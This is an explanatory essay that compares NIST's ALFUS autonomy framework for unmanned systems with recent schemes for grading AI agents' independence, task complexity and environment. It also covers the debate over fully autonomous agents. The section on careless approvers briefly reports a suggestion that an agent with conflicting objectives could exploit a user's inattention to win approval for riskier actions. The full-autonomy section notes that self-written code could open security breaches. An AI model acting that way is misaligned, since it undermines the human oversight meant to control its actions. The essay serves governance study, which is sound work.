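# Grading the independence of AI agents: lessons from autonomy frameworks for unmanned systems

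## What the unmanned-system frameworks graded, and why AI agents raise the same question

An autonomy framework is a scheme for describing how far a machine can do its work without people. The early ones came from research on operating undersea equipment remotely, and engineers later wrote others for cars, aircraft and military robots. A working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began developing one of these later frameworks, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), in 2003. ALFUS grades a machine on how demanding its missions are, how difficult its surroundings are and how little human help it needs. Since 2023, several research groups have proposed similar schemes for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some freedom to choose the steps.

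The reason for grading three things is that the amount of human involvement alone is a misleading measure of autonomy. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, illustrate this with a washing machine. Nobody touches the machine during a wash cycle, so by that measure it is highly autonomous, while a rescue robot that an operator steers through a collapsed building is hardly autonomous. But the washing machine runs a fixed programme in a closed drum, whereas the robot has to cope with rubble, dust and poor radio reception. Huang and colleagues reject the washing machine's high grade and argue that engineers should consider everything a system can do, or has to do, on its own.

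ALFUS defines an unmanned system as a powered physical system, with no human operator aboard, that acts on the physical world to achieve assigned tasks. The system can be mobile or stationary, so a washing machine fits this wording. The definition includes ground, air, surface and underwater vehicles, unattended sensors, and munitions, but excludes missiles, rockets and artillery. An operator's control unit is part of the system if the vehicle needs it to achieve its goals.

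A language-model agent is software that uses a language model to complete a task by taking actions through tools. The model receives a request in ordinary language and produces an instruction, such as a web search or a click on a button. The surrounding software carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents broadly, as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions in an environment. Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), acknowledges that there is no settled definition and instead lists common features, chiefly some independent planning and action over several steps towards a user's goal.

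Software of this kind falls outside the ALFUS definition because it is not a physical system, but it raises the same washing-machine problem. Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs continuously in the background of an application, doing large volumes of sums without supervision. They rate it high in autonomy but low in agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A second agent has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback, so it has more agency and less autonomy. Ranking the two by human involvement alone would place the calculator agent higher.

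### Ladders with one dimension

Most scales of autonomy are a single line of levels, from full human control at the bottom to none at the top. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a risk classification scheme for agents that companies build in-house, traces this tradition to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation for undersea teleoperation. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined that scale into a model of types and levels of human interaction with automation. The best-known descendant is J3016, the engineering society SAE's standard defining levels of driving automation.

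*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the six SAE levels of driving automation. At level 0 the driver does everything. Level 1 adds a single assistance system, and level 2 combines several automated functions while the driver stays engaged. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, with the driver ready to take over. At level 4 it needs no driver under specific conditions, and at level 5 it never needs one.

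A single number is easy to write into a rule, and the TrustX framework cites the SAE levels as proof that a scale can anchor regulation and industry practice in a safety-critical field. Yet the top SAE levels measure more than human involvement. Nobody drives at level 4 or level 5, and the two levels differ in the conditions the car can handle. The scale therefore includes the environment but doesn't grade it separately. This does little harm for cars, because the task is always the same and people can name the conditions (a mapped city, dry weather). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the scale to AI agents in general, and their level of high autonomy still says that the system works alone only "in certain circumstances". Those circumstances are much harder to list for an agent that might book a flight in the morning and rewrite a database in the afternoon.

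Later autonomy scales for AI systems have also graded things other than independence. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls for one autonomy framework to replace several overlapping ones and proposes six levels. The levels are meant to describe only the degree of human intervention in research, but they also depend on how much work the system does. Level 1 covers one bounded task, such as analysing data, and level 2 covers several tasks joined together. Level 4 covers a research programme within a domain that people have defined, and at level 5 the system identifies important problems by itself. A program that analyses a dataset unsupervised therefore stays at level 1. This avoids the washing-machine error, but the level then combines human intervention and amount of work in one number.

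*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell and colleagues, contains another such scale. Its levels rise as the user supplies less input and as the developers write less of the code. These changes often go together, but an agent could write all its own code and still wait for a person's approval before running any of it.

### How ALFUS arrived at three axes

Unlike the car engineers, the ALFUS group could not hold the task constant. Its first workshop, at NIST on 18 July 2003, brought together people from more than 20 military and civilian government organisations who worked with aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and submersibles. They wanted common terms and measures for all of these. *Toward a Generic Model for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2003) presented an early version of the model. It had three tiers, for a subsystem,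 a whole system and a system of systems. Within each tier, it divided the levels by task complexity, environmental complexity, human involvement and a set of quality factors.

In 2004 the group brought in the US Army's Future Combat System, then the largest family of robots the Department of Defense was planning. Because of that connection, the framework's lists of what makes a mission or an environment complex lean towards military cases. There had been 17 workshops by August 2007, and the framework volume followed in December. The vocabulary was in a separate volume. Its second version, NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), is intended to ease communication and reduce confusion among people who build and use unmanned systems.

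The group's central term, "level of autonomy", had caused some of the confusion. At the first workshop it meant the whole three-part grade, but elsewhere, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, autonomy conventionally referred only to human independence. The group eventually adopted that convention, using "level of autonomy" for the human-independence axis alone, with the other two axes as its context. It renamed the three-part grade "contextual autonomous capability", which consists of the missions a system can perform, the environments in which it performs them, and the human independence that "can be allowed" while it does so.

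The three axes are these:

- Mission complexity, or task complexity in more general terms, is how demanding the assigned work is, for example in its time limits, its precision or the coordination it requires.
- Environmental complexity is how difficult the surroundings make that work, through terrain, weather, interference, moving objects and the like.
- Human independence is how little the system relies on people while it performs the mission.

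Each axis has its own set of detailed metrics. The lowest grade of contextual autonomous capability is remote control for simple tasks in a simple environment. The highest is for a system that completes all its assigned missions at the greatest complexity, adapts to broad changes in its environment and can operate without a human. Between these extremes, all three values tend to rise together. The washing machine is an awkward case because it breaks this trend, combining great independence with a simple task in a simple environment.

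The renaming was not quite complete. The 2007 volume still defines level of autonomy in the older way, as an index of a system's capability to perform "assigned autonomous missions", directly above the statement that the term refers to human independence. The washing-machine passage also fits the older usage better. If "level of autonomy" means independence from people during the task, a washing machine arguably has a high level but lacks contextual autonomous capability. This ambiguity matters beyond ALFUS because two people who call the same system "highly autonomous" may mean different quantities.

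The independence axis originally measured human–robot interaction, with larger values meaning more contact with people. The group reversed it so that all three axes would increase in the same direction. It also changed "environmental difficulty" to "environmental complexity" because it found "difficulty" too subjective. Some participants worried that mission and environment were too closely coupled to deserve separate axes. The group kept both, and the volume has a section on how they overlap.

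Huang and colleagues also saw a practical use for separating the axes. They hypothesize that the risk of sending a system on a mission grows with the gap between the capability the mission requires and the capability the system has, and that this gap can lie on any of the axes. A robot may be able to do the task, and to do it without an operator, but still be a bad choice for a building full of smoke. An engineer who knows only that the robot falls one level short can't tell whether to add an operator, simplify the job or buy a better sensor.

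### What the proposals for AI agents grade

The scheme closest to ALFUS came from OpenAI in 2023. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues see no clear line between agents and other AI systems, so they define a system's "agenticness" as the degree to which it can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision. They break this into four components.

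Goal complexity is how challenging the system's goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system could achieve. Required reliability, speed and safety count as part of the goal. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about both programming and law has more goal complexity than a classifier that can only sort the questions into those two subjects. Environmental complexity is how far the system can succeed in settings that span several domains, involve many parties, require work over a long time or call for several external tools. A program that plays any board game expertly scores higher here than one that plays only chess. Adaptability is how well the system reacts to novel or unexpected circumstances. Human customer-service staff are more adaptable than an automated system with fixed rules because they can deal with an unprecedented request. Independent execution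 is how far the system can reliably achieve its goals with limited human intervention or supervision. A car with level 3 driving automation has more independent execution than a car that a person must drive continuously.

Three of the four components of agenticness clearly correspond to ALFUS axes. Adaptability does not, although a table of draft level descriptions at the end of the 2007 volume lists adaptation under mission complexity. The two frameworks also classify some factors differently. Shavit and colleagues count a long working time as part of the environment, whereas Huang and colleagues count time constraints as part of the mission. Shavit and colleagues also include the range of a system's goals in goal complexity, even though they describe agenticness as conceptually distinct from the generality of a system's capabilities. They offer no levels or scores, so they don't have to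 decide such cases.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues instead set out to chart progress towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. They grade systems by generality and by performance against skilled adults, and add a scale of autonomy whose levels include AI as a consultant and AI as a collaborator. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, they tie the levels of autonomy to those of generality and expect autonomy to increase as capability advances.

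Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score AI agents on four dimensions: autonomy, goal complexity, generality and efficacy. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. They keep the scores separate in an agentic profile instead of merging them into one level. *Nature* later published the framework in August 2026 under the title *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*.

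Feng and colleagues instead graded autonomy alone. Their five levels are defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They accept that capability and environment matter, but argue that a developer can fix both and still choose the level of autonomy, which makes it a design decision. They propose that third parties certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The TrustX framework has adopted the five levels.

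| Proposal | Human independence | Task complexity | Environmental complexity | Also graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFUS (2007) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing further |
| Shavit and colleagues | Yes, as independent execution | Yes, as goal complexity | Yes | Adaptability |
| Morris and colleagues | Yes, as levels of autonomy | No | No | Performance, generality |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Yes, as autonomy | Yes, as goal complexity | In part: the kind of environment counts towards efficacy | Causal impact (within efficacy), generality |
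| Feng and colleagues | Yes, as the user's role | No | No, though a certificate would name the environment | Nothing further |

Every proposal grades independence from people, but they cover the environment least well. Only Shavit and colleagues ask how complex it is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel sort environments into simulated, mediated and physical ones, which indicates how much harm an agent could do there but gives little indication of how hard it is to work there.

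Shavit and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and Feng and colleagues cite no ALFUS document, so their references give no evidence that their schemes descend from it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel took their autonomy scale from the SAE levels, and Feng and colleagues built on a definition of autonomy from robotics. Shavit and colleagues reached nearly the same list as the NIST group without citing it, which is weak evidence that the division suits more than military vehicles. The evidence is weak because both groups could have drawn on older ideas that were common in robotics and AI.

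Researchers have also had little occasion to connect the two literatures. In their review of research on governing agentic AI, Raji and Bashir began the last stages of selection with about 995 papers. They removed 552 that dealt with physical devices such as autonomous vehicles, military equipment and drones, reasoning that such devices are governed differently from software. That may well be true for liability or road safety, but it does not mean that the devices need a different description of what they do, where they do it and how much help they get. Shavit and colleagues note that many digital systems are more agentic than most robots.

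Agents make the problem harder because a single "level of autonomy" could refer to an agent's capabilities, its permissions or its behavior. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration*, a proposal for classifying agents by what their design makes possible, distinguishes these three. An agent may be able to execute code and rewrite its own configuration while its permissions and behavior stay at the lowest level, much as company policy may limit an employee with full administrator access to a few everyday tasks. The ALFUS wording is already ambiguous, since it refers both to missions that a system is "capable of performing" and to independence that "can be allowed". This ambiguity doesn't matter for a washing machine, but for an agent with access to a company's files, what the grade can be used for depends on which meaning is intended. The choice of meaning also bears on whether separate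 values for the task, the environment and the independence tell us something about an agent that one level does not, which none of these schemes settles by definition.

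## Degree of human involvement

All of these schemes grade independence from people, but two engineers who apply different schemes to the same agent can arrive at very different levels. Relying on people "a little" may mean that people spend little time on the task, that they make few of the decisions, or that the agent rarely has to contact them. The ALFUS group tried to capture all three on its human-independence axis by combining several measurements.

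### The ALFUS metrics

Huang and colleagues list five metrics for the axis:

- Intervention time is the share of the mission during which operators interact with the system. It runs from nearly 0% to 100%.
- Planning share is the portion of the mission plan that people prepare in advance, also as a percentage.
- Authority is the level at which the operator gives commands. With the most independent systems the operator only assigns a mission. Below that, the operator assigns strategic goals, tactical goals, single tasks or a route, and at the bottom controls an autopilot or the individual motors.
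- Initiative is how far the system manages its own communication with people. At the top it finds the right individuals and negotiates with them. In the middle it asks its operator for approval, and at the bottom people decide what it communicates.
- Workload is how much effort the operator has to make.

Workload is the least settled of the five. The group considered measuring it by the number of screens an operator must handle, the number of mouse clicks a task takes, or the share of time the operator can look away. It also warned that evaluators may disagree and the result depends on the operator's training, experience and physical condition.

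The score for the axis is a weighted average of the metrics. The group had not yet agreed how to set the weights, so in the meantime it used only zero, for an irrelevant metric, and one. A summary table offers a quicker route, with reference descriptions at five points on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Level | What people do | Interaction time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Almost nothing: the system works on its own and negotiates with the appropriate individuals | Approaching zero |
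| 7 | Provide strategic goals, while the system keeps them informed | 6–35% |
| 4 | Approve decisions and provide tactical goals | 36–65% |
| 1 | Make the decisions and provide waypoints | 66–95% |
| 0 | Operate the system by remote control | None given |

Each row of the table pairs an amount of time with a kind of authority. For instance, an operator who approves decisions spends roughly half the mission interacting with the system. The table therefore works only if time and authority increase together.

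Huang and colleagues describe a second way to set levels, which does not depend on time. It divides autonomy into seven functions: sensing, perceiving, analysing, communicating, planning, decision-making and acting. The level depends on who controls these functions. In teleoperation a person controls all of them, and in full autonomy the system does. Between the two are "human lead", "shared" and "UMS lead" (UMS stands for unmanned system). A programme could count any split from 45% to 55% as "shared". The group looks at the system's contribution because people may take part in an operation throughout and still leave much of the work to the machine. For example, a guard may watch a patrol robot on a screen all night without controlling any part of the mission.

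### Four scales for AI agents

Feng and colleagues define each of their five levels by what the user does. They illustrate every level with the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model, tools and computer the same.

- Level 1, operator: the user plans and directs the work. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code, and takes no action unless the user invokes it or approves.
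- Level 2, collaborator: the user and the agent plan together and work in parallel. The agent might read the literature while the user analyses the data. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
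- Level 4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it meets a blocker it cannot resolve, such as a missing password, a failure, or a consequential action that needs a signature. The user can specify beforehand which actions require approval.
- Level 5, observer: the agent makes every decision. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

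The kind of question an agent asks separates level 3 from level 4. Before writing a final report, for example, a level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent chooses a format itself, such as casual bullet points, and asks the user only to confirm it.

*Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, defines six levels by the role of the AI. At level 0, a person does everything without AI. At level 1, the AI is a tool that automates the mundane parts of a task while a person keeps full control. At level 2, it is a consultant that takes on a substantive role, but only when a person invokes it, for example to summarise a set of documents. At level 3, it is an equal collaborator that coordinates goals and tasks with the person. At level 4, it is an expert that drives the interaction, while the person gives guidance and feedback or performs subtasks. At level 5, it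 is an agent, which in this paper means a fully autonomous AI.

"Consultant" therefore refers to an AI that responds when a person asks it something in Morris and colleagues' scheme, but to a user who responds when the AI asks in Feng and colleagues' scheme. "Collaborator" also appears in both, at level 3 in Morris and colleagues' scheme and level 2 in Feng and colleagues'. The product name of OpenAI's Operator adds to the confusion, because Feng and colleagues place it at level 2, where the user is a collaborator, rather than at level 1, where the user is an operator.

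The top levels also differ. Morris and colleagues expect a level 5 AI to act without continuous oversight but to know when to consult people, while Feng and colleagues reserve level 5 for agents that offer no means of consultation. An agent that works alone for a week and then asks a sensible question could be at level 5 in the first scheme but no higher than level 4 in the second.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use six levels. The "principal" here is whoever directs the system:

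- A.0, no autonomy: the system can act only as the principal dictates.
- A.1, restricted: it can carry out a single automated task, and everything else happens under the principal's direct oversight.
- A.2, partial: it can carry out a range of automated tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control.
- A.3, intermediate: it can perform most tasks independently but relies on the principal's input for critical determinations.
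- A.4, high: it can perform all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and the principal maintains oversight when those circumstances do not hold.
- A.5, full: it can perform all tasks without oversight or control.

This scale grades the number of tasks as well as the amount of supervision, so a level depends on which tasks count. A washing machine performs one automated task, which suggests A.1. But if washing is the only task considered, the machine performs every task without oversight, which suggests A.5. The same difficulty arose at the ALFUS workshops, where participants often asked whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a robot when both are fully autonomous. One answer in the volume is that both might have the highest level but differ on the other two axes.

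Mitchell and colleagues' *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* grades systems by how far the language model controls the flow of the program. In a "simple processor", the model has no influence on the flow, and the program just prints the model's output. In a "router", the model chooses between paths that people have written. In a "tool call", people determine what the program does, and the model chooses which function to run and with what inputs. A "multi-step agent" decides which of the available functions to use, when and how, and whether to continue. A "fully autonomous agent" writes and runs new code. At the lower levels, the developer holds much of the human control and may have finished work months before anyone runs the program.

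*Defining AI Agents* distinguishes three of these approaches by what they describe. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the agent's task performance, Morris and colleagues describe the agent's role, and Feng and colleagues describe the user's role. Mitchell and colleagues' scale also describes how control is divided between the model and the code around it. The compendium also reports a scale from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which is easy to apply to a single action. On this scale, the system either only recommends the action, takes it after a person approves, takes it unless a person steps in, or takes it with no human involvement.

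### An agent that stops three times in ten hours

Suppose an agent moves a company's customer records to a new database. It runs for ten hours and stops three times for approval, which takes a person one minute each time. Human involvement is 3 minutes out of 600, or 0.5%.

The agent belongs near the top of the ALFUS scale if it is graded by interaction time, but at level 4 if it is graded by what the person does. The table lists level 4 as "human approves decisions", with an interaction time of 36% to 65%. At one minute each, the person would have to give at least 216 approvals to reach that range. The detailed metrics also conflict. The agent scores high on authority and planning, because a user who typed one sentence of instructions has assigned a whole mission and prepared almost none of the plan. It scores lower on initiative, where asking the operator for approval is the fourth-highest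 of seven steps. Averaging these scores would give the agent a fairly high grade without showing that they conflict.

Feng and colleagues would put the agent at level 4, one below the top of their scale. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, it is at A.3 if the approvals are critical determinations, and arguably at A.4 if it needs them only in unusual circumstances. The approvals do not affect its rating on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, where it is a multi-step agent if it uses only functions that its developers supplied, and a fully autonomous agent if it writes and runs its own migration scripts.

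A person can keep authority over a software agent's decisions without spending much time on it, partly because software can often wait. An operator who approves the decisions of a vehicle in traffic has to keep following what it does, because the traffic doesn't stop while the operator thinks. A database migration can usually stop for an hour, so the agent running it can ask a question and wait for the answer. But an agent that trades shares may lose money by waiting.

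The time a person spends supervising an agent doesn't show how much authority they have over it, partly because the surrounding software can enforce a limit without anyone watching. If the software blocks every deletion until a person agrees, that person has complete authority over deletions but may exercise it for only one minute a day. The time doesn't show what is at stake either, since one approval may settle the format of a summary and another may destroy the only copy of the old records. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the five user roles for regulated settings, similarly distinguishes whether a person must approve an action, which depends on the design of the interaction, from whether anyone can undo it, which is a property of the action itself.

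The time share also changes with the speed of the agent. If the agent did its part of the migration ten times as fast, the person's three minutes would be about 5% of the run. At a hundred times the speed, they would be a third of it, which would put the agent in the ALFUS band for 6% to 35% even though the person did the same work. Slow replies have the opposite effect. If one request goes unanswered for twelve hours, the human share falls to about 0.2%, and the agent looks more independent because the wait made the run longer.

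For systems in which either the human or the robot can take the initiative, Huang and colleagues suggest a different measure, "neglect tolerance", which is how long a robot can go without attention. If its stops are evenly spaced, the migration agent works for about two and a half hours between them. That figure describes the agent's independence better than the percentage does, but it does not measure its authority.

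Initiative, meaning who decides when the agent should ask, is a separate matter. The user may have listed the actions that require approval. Otherwise the agent has to judge which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues count doing so reliably among the open problems of level 4. Suppose the agent takes a thousand steps and recognises three of the four that matter. The user then has full authority over those three and no influence on the fourth. If the user had listed the same three actions in advance, the agent would also have stopped three times, so the number of stops does not show who chose them.

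Morris and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's observation that high levels of automation can coexist with high levels of human control. The migration agent is an example when the three approvals cover every action that could do lasting damage.

A description of an agent's independence should state how much time people spend, what they can decide, and who determines when they make those decisions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, provides part of this information. It assigns each agent one of the five user-role levels and separately records which actions need explicit approval, whether an approval covers one action or all the following ones, whether the user can revoke it, and how the user can stop the agent.

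### Careless approvers, AI users and changing involvement

An approver may click "approve" without reading. If the agent stops as often as before but the person approves after two seconds each time, the level assigned by Feng and colleagues stays the same, because they define autonomy by how developers design the agent to operate. On the ALFUS time metric, human involvement falls from 0.5% to about 0.02%. The operator's workload also falls, so the agent scores as slightly more independent. This change is in the right direction, but the score would be the same if the approver were an expert who needed only two seconds because the answer was obvious.

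Permitted autonomy, the most independence that designers or users allow an agent, can differ from observed autonomy, which is how independently the agent actually works. When a user approves actions carelessly, permitted autonomy stays at level 4 while observed autonomy comes close to level 5. The gap could also grow over time. Feng and colleagues suggest that an agent whose objectives conflict with its user's could exploit the user's inattention and gradually win approval for riskier actions.

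*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes autonomy levels for security work on software, tries to exclude rubber-stamping through its definition of approval. An approval counts only if the person sees the evidence, where it came from and how uncertain it is, and forms a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. The last requirement is demanding because a request for approval is normally itself a recommendation. The person would have to examine the state of the database and decide what should happen before learning that the agent proposes to delete a table. This may be practical for three decisions in ten hours, but it is unlikely to be practical for three hundred.

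*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses levels whose informal names describe the person's attention: "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". But a person can look at a request without thinking about it. The levels themselves express how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume, and a signature may still settle who is answerable even if the signer did not read the request. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI, points out that the person interacting with an AI system may not have chosen its level of autonomy or bear institutional responsibility for the results.

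The user may also be a machine, since Feng and colleagues define a user as any entity, human or AI, that makes the initial request for an agent's services. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent, which makes the chatbot the medical agent's user. If the medical agent needed the chatbot's approval for each action, it would have a low level of autonomy even if no person ever saw its work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly allow that external direction, which usually comes from people, could come from another AI system or a control mechanism.

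The ALFUS axis leads to a different result because it measures independence from humans. Approval from another program does not add to human intervention time. The chatbot and the medical agent would form one system, just as an operator's control unit can count as part of an unmanned system, and the grade would depend on how much they relied on people together.

Both answers are useful for different purposes. An engineer who connects two agents needs to know how often one will wait for the other. Someone who wants to know whether a person can intervene has to follow the chain of requests back to the nearest human. A rating such as "level 1" is misleading if it doesn't specify whose involvement it means, because an agent may depend heavily on its AI user while the whole arrangement runs with no human involvement.

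Human involvement can also change during a task. Suppose a user and an agent spend half an hour planning a piece of software together, the agent writes it alone for nine hours, and the user spends a final half-hour approving every step of its release. The user is active for one hour out of ten, and an interaction time of 10% falls in the second-highest ALFUS band. But this average doesn't describe any stage of the job, because the agent resembles a level 2 agent during the planning, works without any contact for nine hours, and does nothing without permission during the release.

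Huang and colleagues anticipated such cases. ALFUS levels are typically nominal, meaning that they describe a system or a task as a whole. The instantaneous level may change with conditions during a mission, within the limits of the system's design. The group did not settle how the two should relate. A nominal level could be the average over the mission, the level that lasts longest or the highest level reached. These rules give different results for the software project, and a person worried about unsupervised actions would want to know the highest level.

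A user can raise a software agent's level with one click, even in the middle of a job. One option recorded in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* is to approve all following actions, which makes a supervised agent largely unsupervised. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include such variation in their definition of level A.4, where the agent acts alone in specified circumstances and the principal is in charge otherwise. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* goes further and sets a maximum level for each class of action in each phase of the work. In the software project, the agent could then code independently but would need approval for every release step. Such a rule takes longer to state than a single level, but the user can see from it when the agent will stop.

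### The dispute over full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Their central claim is that the more control people cede to an agent, the greater the risk to people. To support it, they collected statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports. From these they derived 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how greater autonomy affects each one.

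More autonomous agents may assist people better and save them time, but their errors take longer to find. According to the analysis, greater autonomy brings only more risk to privacy, safety, security and flexibility. Operations that are harmless individually can be harmful in sequence, and an agent with broad access can delete files or spend money as its user could, without setting off an alarm.

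Security is the most specific reason for drawing the line at the fifth level. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block communication with third parties. At the fifth, an agent can create new code and open security breaches that its developers did not foresee. "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and favors semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. The paper extends this preference to artificial general intelligence, rejecting the view that such a system would have to be fully autonomous.

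The paper also cites a false alarm from 1980, when computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The incident is good evidence for keeping human judgement between a computer's output and an irreversible act, but weaker evidence against autonomy in general, because much of the danger lay in the consequences of acting. The paper's analysis of values is also qualitative, so it supports the claim that risk rises with autonomy but can't show how much the step from the fourth level to the fifth adds.

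Feng and colleagues, who cite this position, accept that the risks of a level 5 agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases, since simple errors can compound when nobody intervenes. They defend two exceptions. One is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. The other is work that human intervention demonstrably makes worse, for example because the information is too complex for the user to understand and they would introduce errors the agent would have avoided.

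The closed environment answers much of the safety argument, provided that it stays closed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are stricter, and consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are both robustly aligned (they reliably serve the intended purposes) and significantly limited. The argument from worse results gives a reason to keep the user out of individual decisions, but not to remove the user's power to stop the agent, and Feng and colleagues retain an off-switch for that purpose. Yet a user who can't understand the work may not know when to press it, and Feng and colleagues leave open what monitoring tools such a user would need.

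Part of the disagreement comes from the two definitions of full autonomy. A level 5 agent might use only the functions its developers supplied, in which case Mitchell and colleagues would class it as a multi-step agent and not prohibit it. Feng and colleagues give their example agent a code-execution tool at every level, including those where the user can take over at any moment. If that agent writes and runs a new program, it fits the highest level in Mitchell and colleagues' table, although their prohibition covers only code that goes beyond predefined constraints. The two positions conflict most directly over an agent that writes its own code without such constraints inside a sealed environment. Feng and colleagues would allow careful development of it, while Mitchell and colleagues make no exception for containment.

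## Complexity of the task

An agent that works for ten hours without contacting anyone may be solving a hard problem or copying files. To tell these cases apart, ALFUS divides a mission into its parts, while researchers who test language-model agents mostly measure how long people take to do the same task.

### Dividing a mission into skills

Huang and colleagues divide a mission into tasks, the tasks into subtasks, and so on down to basic skills. Evaluators rate the lowest-level parts and work upwards, although the group had not settled how to combine the scores. In the volume's example, the mission of reconnoitring a route includes following another unit tactically, which includes moving to a standoff position. A full breakdown of a large military operation could have nine levels, from an army division down to a single actuator. A simpler version has three: group tasks, vehicle tasks and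 skills. If engineers are still designing the system and can't yet list its skills, they can rate the first level of tasks instead.

The same method works for a small software job. Suppose an online shop prints the wrong date on some invoices, and a developer asks an agent to fix the fault. The job divides into four subtasks and nine steps:

- Reproduce the fault: find an affected order, write a test for it, and run the test to see it fail.
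- Find the cause: search the code for the date calculation and read it.
- Repair the code: edit the calculation and run all the tests.
- Hand over the work: write a summary and submit the change for review.

The table applies the main ALFUS metrics for mission complexity to this job.

| Metric | What evaluators consider | The invoice fault |
|---|---|---|
| Task decomposition | Numbers of levels, subtasks and skills | Three levels, four subtasks, nine steps |
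| Type of task | Number of functions and systems involved | One function, one agent |
| Demands of the task | Kinds of knowledge, precision, risk, how fast the goals change | Programming, time zones and invoicing rules; low risk; a fixed goal |
| Decision space | Number of choices, and how they affect each other | One important choice: correct the date when the shop stores it or when it prints it |
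| Collaboration | The level at which systems work together, and the data they share | None |
| Dynamic planning | How much the mission varies, and how much of it the system can do without a prepared plan | Little variation; the agent makes the whole plan |
| Situation awareness | Scope in space and time, from the system's own state to the wider strategy | The present code and the other pages that use the same date |

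The ALFUS summary table also describes mission complexity at its five reference levels. Level 0 covers the simplest yes-or-no tasks, and level 1 covers the work of a subsystem. Level 4 covers a whole vehicle's task with limited replanning, level 7 covers team missions with a lot of replanning, and level 10 covers missions by teams of teams that plan everything in real time. The invoice job is probably at level 4 or slightly below.

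Dividing the job also shows that the difficulty lies in the edit, which requires a decision that could break other pages. The other eight steps are routine, so the number of parts is only one metric of complexity. Huang and colleagues similarly note that a mission for many teams tends to be complex, but a task for one vehicle can be too if it needs rich knowledge or involves great uncertainty, such as identifying one person in a large city.

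That number also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the task. The invoice job has hundreds of parts if each keystroke counts as a skill, but may have only three or four if the agent can write a script that searches, edits and tests in one go. The ALFUS group wanted a standard way of dividing tasks for this reason, and adopted one that NIST had developed for controlling robots. Two people evaluating a software agent would first have to agree on what counts as a skill.

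Another problem is that some of the metrics describe the system instead of the mission. Dynamic planning, for example, includes the percentage of the mission that the system can perform without a prepared plan, but the human-independence axis already includes the share of the plan that people prepare. An agent that plans everything from one sentence of instructions could therefore gain points on both axes for the same fact.

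### Levels of goal complexity

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents on a six-level scale of goal complexity, from GC.0 to GC.5. An agent's level rises with the complexity of the goals it can pursue. A program that only sorts messages into two folders would be near the bottom, and an agent that could plan and run a long research project would be much higher. An agent keeps its level when someone gives it an easy job, whereas an ALFUS evaluator would give the easy job a low score.

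Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest several proxies for measuring goal complexity, including plan length, Kolmogorov complexity and complexity classes. Plan length is the most usable because an evaluator can count steps. The count should come from a good reference plan, since an agent that takes wrong steps may need ninety to fix the invoice fault without the task being any more complex. Evaluators also need to agree on the size of a step, as they do with ALFUS.

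The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No general procedure can calculate this length, and it often doesn't reflect how difficult the work is. A page of random digits has high Kolmogorov complexity for its size because no program much shorter than the page can produce it, but copying the page is easy. The goal of winning at chess takes a few lines to specify, but winning may be very hard.

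Complexity classes group problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. They describe whole families of problems, usually according to their worst cases. Finding the shortest tour through a set of cities is hard in this sense, but anyone can solve it for four cities by trying every route. The invoice fault is a single job with no obvious input size, so it has no natural class. Both ideas help explain what complexity could mean, but neither gives an evaluator a score for an ordinary task.

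### The time horizon

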